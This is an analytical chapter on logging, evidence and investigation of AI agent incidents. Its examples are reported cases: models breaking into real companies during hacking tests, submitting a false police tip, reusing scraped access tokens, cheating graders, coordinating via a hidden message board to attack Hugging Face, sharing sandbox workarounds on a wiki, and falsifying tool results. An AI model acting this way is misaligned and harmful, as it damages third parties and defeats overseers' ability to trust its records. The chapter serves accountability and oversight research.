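A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches the original one. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, text of entry *n*)

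Here H is the hash function. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log this way using SHA-256, a standard hash function. The idea is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents, and a related structure is used across the internet to check website certificates. The table shows a chain of three entries from the office server, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer).

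| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List folders by size | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Delete exports_old | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | Check free space | b409 | 52da |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Delete temp_files". A checker who recomputes the entry's hash gets e83f, which doesn't match the stored value, b409. The forger could replace b409 with e83f, but entry 3 still contains b409 as its previous hash. So the forger also has to update entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from 52da to 19f7. The new chain is consistent, so only someone who had kept a copy of 52da elsewhere could show that the log had changed.

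That outside copy is called an anchor, and without one a hash chain gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a system for robots controlled by language models, notes that an attacker can delete the log or substitute a new chain. The system signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate service. The interval matters because someone can cut off everything after the last anchor and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high, and once per mission for a low-risk simulator.

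But suppose the scaffold ran a search for invoices and recorded "List folders by size" as entry 1. The chain computes 7c1e from the false text, entry 2 builds on 7c1e, and every entry passes the check. An anchor doesn't help, because it only proves that the false text was there from the start. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a programming scaffold called aider omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. Aider's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs, but their outside ledger revealed the falsification in each one.

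Record integrity has two parts, and a hash chain covers only one of them. It can show that a record hasn't changed since it was written, but not that it was true in the first place. It also can't show that the records are complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with blockchain anchors, lists completeness as a non-goal. A vendor's "tamper-proof logs" may be useful, but a buyer should also ask who writes them.

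The same fingerprints help after an incident, when evidence passes between people. Investigators should copy the disk before anyone restores a backup over it, hash each file as they receive it, and note who wrote it, who exported it and when. Zhao's worksheet for the email case does part of this by naming a writer and a supplier for each log. The identity team exports the approvals, and the IT department exports the gateway's deliveries. If somebody later disputes a file, investigators can use the hash to check whether it has changed since they received it, but not to find out what the IT department did before exporting it.

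### Privacy, cost and retention

A complete record of an office agent's work contains whatever the agent read, which may include customers' addresses, salaries and passwords, so the log is itself worth stealing. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and keeping only what an investigation requires. *aiAuthZ* lets an operator erase old content without breaking the hash chain, because the chain's fingerprints cover the decisions and the digests of the content rather than the encrypted content itself. The remaining record proves what kind of call the agent made and whether the system allowed it, but an investigator can no longer use it to find out what the agent had read.

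Zhao suggests that an independent record should hold only the fields needed to check a stated claim, while *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* calls for complete inputs and outputs by default. Zhao's approach is enough when the question is known beforehand, such as whether a person approved each email, but incidents mostly raise questions that nobody specified in advance. It would be reasonable to keep everything for a short period and the minimal fields for much longer, and to stop deleting records as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

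Records kept for only a short period may be deleted before anyone notices a problem. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. If the firm didn't look for its invoices until the end of the tax year, a log of the deletion kept for 30 days would probably be gone. The paper recommends longer periods for riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases through a user's account, even before anyone reports a problem.

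Storage space is a weaker reason to limit text logs than to limit file snapshots. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times their space, because two of the scaffolds rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Snapshots can take up far more. On the office server, a snapshot on the same disk would have kept the 40 gigabytes that the agent deleted, so the deletion would have freed no space. It makes more sense to log all the text, but take snapshots only before actions that are hard to undo and store them on another disk.

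### Standards and legal duties

Common formats would make it easier to combine logs from different companies. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software produces about its own operation, is working on conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends this to agents.

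The conventions have changed often. A release history from the database company Greptime (2026) shows that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development" there, with no official release as of 21 August. Firms can already use them but should record which version they followed. A shared format also doesn't determine who writes the log or whether it is complete.

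Two formal standards are further along. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that under the European draft, companies use risk management to identify which events to log, and that the draft refers to the international standard for help. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage. By late September, Zhao listed the European draft as under approval and the international one as still a final draft.

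The EU AI Act contains logging duties for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute, a German AI organisation, notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is a clear improvement on 30 days, but as Zhao observes, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

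These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards as one reason. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

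Many agents will stay outside these rules even then. An agent counts as high-risk only if it has certain uses, and tidying an office server probably isn't one of them. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amending regulation also gives the EU's AI Office powers over the systems it supervises directly. The Office can order an operator to retain data and documents, and it can seal records during an inspection. These powers are separate from the duty to report serious incidents, and they apply only to logs that still exist when the Office acts.

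## Finding incidents in large numbers of runs

Even good logs are of little use until somebody reads the right ones. Between April and July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had the transcripts, but nobody noticed the break-ins until the company searched for such cases in late July.

### How incidents come to light

Live monitoring is the only method that can stop an incident while it is happening. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

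That person still has to judge the alert correctly. According to the timeline in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to evaluations and decided they didn't need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face began twelve days later. Tracing traffic to a test identifies the system that produced it, but doesn't show whether that system is doing something it shouldn't.

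Victims raise the alarm less often than one might expect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the activity when Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded malware to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but PyPI's team learned where it had come from only when Anthropic contacted them. Victims mostly see a strange login or some spam, and nothing that obviously points to an AI agent. Even the student who caught the malware from AISI's test didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent.

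That leaves searches after the event, by the developer or by outsiders.

### Anthropic's search of its hacking tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber evaluations. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs (single test sessions) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, had identified three incidents by the second, and published its findings on 30 July.

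Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests involved. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the PyPI package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

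Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026, earlier than the July post's date of April for the first incidents.

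Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

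This is evidence against many further break-ins, but it is weaker than the size of the scan suggests. The scan found all four known incidents, but a scan that recognised only 70 percent of incidents would still do so about 24 percent of the time (0.7 to the fourth power), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first stage also removed some 472 million transcripts from review. If an agent had deleted files on an internal server and its transcript contained no web address, that transcript would probably have been among those removed.

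### The October review

The phrase "similar or worse severity" turned out to matter. On 9 October, Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers milder misconduct. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples of all four categories:

- **Running commands on other people's servers.** Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the same server, and used it to finish the calculation there.
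- **Submitting real forms.** An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after it failed to load its practice copy or closed it by accident.
- **Getting round restrictions on public data.** Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly.
- **Getting round limits on Anthropic's own tools.** Several models used free link shorteners to avoid a length limit on web addresses.

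The Insider adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

In the most disturbing case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false police tip. On 18 July, it was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It claimed in the tip to remember someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis could change this view.

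The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The department called the delay in finding and reporting it unacceptable.

Haiku sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its July search. That search covered only hacking tests, so it could not have found the tip.

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems right, but in Philadelphia the impact was minimal partly because of a spam filter. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new detection and blocking tools blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This test has the same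 weakness as finding the four break-ins again, since the tools may do worse on misconduct that nobody has described yet. The review is continuing, so more cases are likely.

### Runs nobody searched, and incidents the search missed

The January break-in stayed hidden because the search never reached its transcript. An incident can also go unnoticed in a transcript that the search did cover. If incidents are spread evenly across the runs, the two failures combine like this:

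incidents found ≈ incidents that occurred × completeness × detection rate

Completeness is the share of relevant runs included in the searched data. The detection rate is the share of incidents in that data that the search detects. If 20 incidents occurred, and a search covered 80 percent of the relevant runs and detected 70 percent of the incidents in them, it would find about 11.

To check that no runs are missing, investigators need a separate list of every run, for example from the system that starts the jobs, to compare with the transcripts they have. Anthropic found its missing set because it happened to need those transcripts for another purpose. Reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed the gap.

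To check the detection rate, people can read a random sample themselves. Suppose that Anthropic's staff had drawn 3,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, read each one carefully and found no incidents. If a share *p* of all the runs contained an incident, the chance of drawing 3,000 without one would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

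(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The limit is therefore close to 0.1 percent. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.) A sample of 3,000 runs with no incidents is thus compatible with incidents in up to about 141 of the 141,006 runs, although the actual search found only six such runs.

The figure of 141 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number could easily be zero. But investigators can learn very little about events this rare from a sample of this size. If the search had missed six more runs, a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them about 88 percent of the time. To rule out ten or more missed runs with 95 percent confidence, staff would have to read about 36,500 transcripts and find none.

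The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every incident in the runs they read. If they recognise only 80 percent, the limit rises from 141 to about 176. The limit applies only to the runs from which staff drew the sample, so it would not have covered the set that Anthropic overlooked.

Reading the riskiest runs first would be more efficient. All four break-ins happened in tests from the same supplier, so that supplier's tests are the obvious place to start. But a sample chosen this way can't put an upper limit on the number of incidents in the other runs, so investigators would still want a random sample too.

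Investigators can also plant transcripts of known incidents among the ordinary ones and count how many the search finds. It is difficult to make the planted cases realistic enough. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the real incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

### A German-language wiki

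Outsiders don't have transcripts, so they look for what agents leave behind on public websites. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They found a great deal of it on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

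The agents seem to have been working on timed web-research tasks in which they were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found that some requests for a web page could also make an edit. They then used the wiki to share answers and ways around the restrictions of their sandboxes. When an administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup whose name started with "ZZZ".

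Several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others, suggested that these were OpenAI's agents. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. ABC Color's *Agentes de OpenAI usaron una web alemana para comunicarse entre ellos* (2026) reports that 98.5 percent of the edits came from servers on Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI uses, but so do many other companies.

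The visits to the wiki were stronger evidence of a link to OpenAI than the names and servers were. An impostor could have copied the names and rented the servers, but would have had much more trouble getting OpenAI's staff to visit the site. Internet addresses related to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped almost completely the next day. On 26 June, the logs recorded visits from 33 such addresses.

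*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by the Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Public traces can't supply this kind of evidence. When the story appeared on 4 September, OpenAI did not confirm to the news agency EFE that the agents were its own, but it later confirmed this publicly. The attribution is now about as firm as it could be without the transcripts. The agents' motives are much less certain, because the researchers had no access to their chain of thought.

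### Requests to a US government site

Transluce investigated a case with a less direct link to OpenAI. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests to other sites. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's site for civil rights data. One of them added "OR 1=1" to a query. Because that condition is always true, a badly protected database might return everything it holds, but this attempt failed.

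The requests included codes for the 2017–2018 school year, victims of race-related bullying and four states. These match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web-research problems from Google. The match is good evidence that the agents were trying to answer that question, but it doesn't identify their developer, because anyone can run a public benchmark.

The main clue to the developer is a tag beginning with "oai", which appeared in more than 10,000 of the requests. Nearly all the tagged requests used the codes for the DeepSearchQA question. The sender chose the tag, like the account names on the wiki, so it could be faked, although a random impostor would have had little reason to put it in requests to an obscure database. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents interacted unexpectedly with several US government sites. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government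 Websites, Researchers Say* names two of them, the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI's agents likely probed the Education Department too, but the published traces don't prove it.

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attacks. The requests used methods similar to those of agents the researchers had linked to OpenAI, and came at around the same time, but the researchers did not confidently attribute them to the company. Their caution was sensible, because agents built on other developers' models have also tried to get past websites' defences during benchmark runs.

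Resemblance is stronger evidence when several features match a case whose origin is already known. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined the records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had used it to reach sites they couldn't open directly. These agents targeted many of the same data sources as the agents on the wiki, and their activity collapsed on the same day as the wiki edits. The investigators linked two of three attempted hacks to the wiki group based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They found no sign that any of the three had succeeded, but the service also allows private scans, which they couldn't see.

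### Why counts of known incidents are not rates

The number of known incidents depends heavily on how many people are looking, so it can rise without agents behaving any worse. Less than a week after the wiki report, its researchers had added ten more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. They had not linked most of the new sites to any company, and one researcher told Reuters that the total amount of such activity was unknown.

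Incident counts also lag behind events, often by months. The dates for the Australian case come from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

| Incident | Date | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | About 7 months |
| Agents writing on DseWiki | From 24 May | Outside researchers found it in late August | About 3 months |
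| Probe of the US Department of Education | 17 June | Transluce told the department on 25 September | 14 weeks |
| Access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September | 12 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic found it on 28 September | 10 weeks |

With delays like these, a graph of known incidents by month will tend to fall towards the end even if agents are behaving no better, because nobody has found the latest ones yet.

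It isn't clear what to count. The wiki affair could be counted as one incident, 3,103 agents or 14,666 edits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and it has at least three entries for these events. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts them in spring 2024. The third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines them with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI says was unrelated. Totals and trends over time calculated from these entries will therefore be wrong.

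The total number of runs is usually unknown, as it is for METR's 44 incidents. Anthropic's July search is an exception, having identified six runs out of 141,006. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 acted outside its task about 5,000 times as often. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of runs, since AISI's agents all had open internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained it, whether or not it did. Anthropic's rate is therefore a minimum for that set of runs and a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real company when it had the chance.

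## Reconstructing what the agents did

When a search turns up an incident, investigators usually have a few suspicious transcripts and know little about what happened around them. They then have to work out what the agents did, in what order, and how much of the relevant activity their records contain. This was unusually hard for the attack on Hugging Face because hundreds of agents took part, and a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

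The fullest public account of what the agents did comes from Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August.

### The course of the attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given one started looking for a way to cheat.

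The agents could all install software from the same internal package store. On 8 July, an agent that later took the name PHASEONE10841 found that it could leave messages there, and it asked for ideas about a task it believed was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the test.

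The attack grew out of that effort. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got data out of one of the company's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join. By about 16:00 UTC, another agent was running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In all, about 700 agents took part.

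Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators picked out as the main coordinators. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Three visits

The investigators established this sequence from a copy of the message board, which shows what the agents told one another, and a set of transcripts, which show what each agent did and how it reasoned. The board was hard to use alone because its messages were strings of abbreviations written for readers working on the same problems, and because it wasn't clear at first whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent.

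On their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full board of about 1.2 million entries. In the draft they sent to OpenAI the next day, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were and had barely had time to look at the board.

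The 1.2 million entries represent far fewer messages, because agents had cut their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as an entry. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and about 63,000 other messages, and believe that a few thousand more messages remain among the entries they couldn't classify. The count depends on the method. Their table of message types adds up to about 70,000 messages without the files, and a separate count based on the transcripts came to about 110,000, probably because it included messages that agents had failed to post. "More than 70,000 messages and files" is therefore a reasonable summary, but not an exact total.

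During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and could begin to connect them with the board. They took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. They submitted a much longer report, but warned OpenAI that they could be missing important events because their transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the attack. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the same test and estimated the share at roughly 30 percent.

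How OpenAI chose the 285 transcripts was probably as much of a problem as their number. Staff had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a sensible way to find the agents that broke in, but it would tend to miss agents that had spent days on other cheating projects, and those projects explain how so many agents came to be working together. After the second visit, the investigators knew what kinds of messages the agents sent and roughly how their conventions had developed, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

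For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts of the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, for the board's address. An outsider can understand this rule and think about what it would miss, which is much harder with a list of suspicious keywords. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Combined with the original 285, they came to about 1,300 different transcripts, so the new search must have missed roughly 100 of the original set. Some of those may have come from other dates, or from agents that showed signs of the intrusion without using the main board.

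With the larger set, the investigators could trace almost any message to its author, which made them confident that each name usually referred to a single agent. This also let them follow the large cheating projects from beginning to end and see how the attack had developed from one of them. They learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was an agent's name, not the first phase of a joint project as they had thought. It usually referred to a successor to PHASEONE10841 that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor gave out hundreds of assignments to other agents, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

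Some findings still rest on the smaller set. For example, the investigators looked at between 10 and 30 of the 285 transcripts to check whether agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and didn't repeat this check on the full set. The conclusion may well be right, but it describes agents that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion.

### Tracing messages to their authors

The test that had exposed the gap in August also provided the best evidence that the final set was nearly complete. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI analysis agent search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, only a likely author for six, and neither for one.

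The test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records. If OpenAI had left a group of agents out of the transcripts, whether deliberately or not, their messages would still have been on the board, and the search would have failed to find who wrote them.

The investigators published no confidence intervals, so the table gives 95 percent intervals calculated from the counts using the exact binomial method.

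| Transcripts | Result | 95 percent interval | Published conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, investigators' search | 3 of 15 authors | 4 to 48 percent | A minority of the attack |
| About 285, OpenAI's repeat of the same search | 6 of 15 authors | 16 to 68 percent | None given separately |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | 25 percent of about 300 messages | 20 to 30 percent | Roughly 30 percent |
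| About 1,300, exact action found | 93 of 100 messages | 86 to 97 percent | "A bit over 90%" of activity |
| About 1,300, likely author found | 99 of 100 messages | 94.6 to nearly 100 percent | "Well over 95%" from agents in the set |

Finding only three of the fifteen authors at first was a good reason to ask for more data, but the sample was too small to show how much was missing. After OpenAI found three more of the fifteen, the result was even compatible with a set that held most of the attack. OpenAI's sample of 300 was large enough to show how much was missing. OpenAI measured 25 percent and raised its estimate to 30 percent because the search sometimes missed authors who were in the set.

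For the final set, "a bit over 90%" fairly describes 93 in 100, although the true figure could be as low as 86 percent. The claim of "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since the confidence interval starts just below 95 percent. It may still be true, and a larger test could have confirmed it without much more work. If the search had found authors for 990 of 1,000 messages, the interval would have been about 98 to 99.5 percent.

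The published results also contain a small error. The rows of the detailed table add up to 101 messages, so one message probably appears twice. If it belongs in another row, the interval for exact actions moves by only about one percentage point.

The test measures the share of messages, not of agents. About 1,200 agents wrote about 63,000 messages, an average of a little over 50 each. If 1 percent of the messages came from agents outside the set, those 630 or so messages could have come from a dozen agents that wrote the average number or from a hundred that wrote about six each. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever posting to the main board wouldn't affect the result. The figure of about 700 attackers is therefore best understood as the number the investigators identified in these transcripts, and the true number could be somewhat higher.

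### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but none for the actions in between, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times within the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators would have known what each agent did but not which agent did it first.

They used the moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance when it ran a command that prints the date, or when a web server included the time in its reply. Between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ at step *k*₁ and the time *t*₂ at step *k*₂, the estimate for a step *k* between them is:

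*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *k*₁) / (*k*₂ − *k*₁)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240. The formula puts step 230 at 14:07:30. But if step 235 ran a program that took eight minutes, the other steps took about three seconds each, so step 230 happened at about 14:01:30, six minutes earlier than the estimate.

To measure such errors, the investigators removed known times one at a time, estimated each from the times around it, and compared the estimate with the real value. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds. Ninety percent of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

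These results probably overstate how well the method usually performs. Known times tend to cluster, so a time the investigators removed usually had another close by, while many ordinary actions lie in long stretches with no known times. The test also used only times with another known time on each side, so it provides little evidence about the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where the investigators had to extend the pattern from one side or fall back on the recorded start or end.

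OpenAI also looked up the real times of 20 actions for them. The agent had seen the time for ten of these actions, and those times were right to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, and they were right to within a few minutes. This is a better test because it doesn't depend on where agents happened to check the clock, but ten estimates are very few. Large errors in about a quarter of estimated times would still be compatible with these results, by the same calculation as for a random sample with no incidents.

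The timing is easily accurate enough to put the main events in order. The first extraction of data and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers were about eleven hours apart, so an error of a few minutes in either time doesn't change their order. The timing is much less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first, particularly near the start of a run.

Exact times alone can't show that one agent influenced another. As the board filled up, some agents created personal mailboxes so that replies to them wouldn't get lost. The first known mailbox dates from the evening of 9 July, and another agent made one about five hours later. The investigators believe that the second agent didn't copy the first, because its reasoning suggests that it came up with the idea itself after noticing that the main list had become too long. The earliest clear case of copying they found came later.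 The transcript shows an agent opening somebody else's new mailbox, reasoning about the advantages and then making its own.

Why the attack ended is less clear. The investigators think that some outside process killed the agents that stopped at 01:30 on 12 July, because so many stopped together and they had not seen agents discuss a point at which many would run out of budget at once. The investigators did not read the ends of those agents' transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI's records of when it started and stopped jobs would probably settle the question. If something shut the coordinators down by accident, the attack may have faded that morning for reasons unrelated to what the agents wanted or what Hugging Face did to stop them.

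### Missing and falsified records

The seven messages that the search couldn't trace to an exact action show how records go missing. Three were posted between half an hour and three and a half hours after the end of the sending agent's transcript, which had probably been cut short. Two others fell into gaps left by resets, which returned an agent's computing environment to an earlier state. A reset wiped the most recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but left the agent's messages on the board. Both messages came from the same agent, which had remarked in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending.

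The investigators estimated from the timing and length of the resets that this caused the loss of about 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board. That fits with the tracing test, in which about 7 percent of actions were missing for all reasons combined. But OpenAI redacted parts of the calculation, so outsiders can't check it.

The message board was also an incomplete record, because agents left messages in other parts of the package store and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95 percent of the communication that went through the package store. The investigators found this plausible but did not examine it carefully. If both this figure and the tracing result are right, the investigators had both the message and the action that sent it for roughly 88 percent of that communication (0.95 × 0.93). That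 is high coverage for an incident of this size and more than enough to establish that the agents cooperated, but it isn't enough to rule out a rare event, such as a single agent trying to warn a human through some other channel.

Somebody may also have changed the board before the investigators saw it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Investigators had seen agents try this earlier and fail. The investigators think serious tampering is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it, but they had no transcripts from those last days and couldn't rule it out.

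There is much less evidence of the agents' earlier activity. They had already used the package store as a message board in May and June, in training runs and other tests, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that date, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which it told the investigators had erased the old messages. According to OpenAI's own technical report, however, the company took the old store offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both statements could be true, since the new store could have started empty while OpenAI kept the old disks. If those disks still hold the earlier messages, investigators could find out whether the July agents were repeating habits that had developed weeks before.

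Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, all of these falsifications were small tests. They still weaken any conclusion that depends on a transcript alone, because the transcript might not reveal a more careful falsification. The best protection is a record that the agents could not have written.

### What Hugging Face recorded

Every command that reached Hugging Face should also have left a trace there. If a transcript shows a successful request to a Hugging Face server and the server's log has a matching request at the same time, the agent would have had to falsify both records to deceive an investigator. A request with no match in the log is harder to interpret, because the agent may have invented it, the server may not have logged it, or the clocks may have been out of sync.

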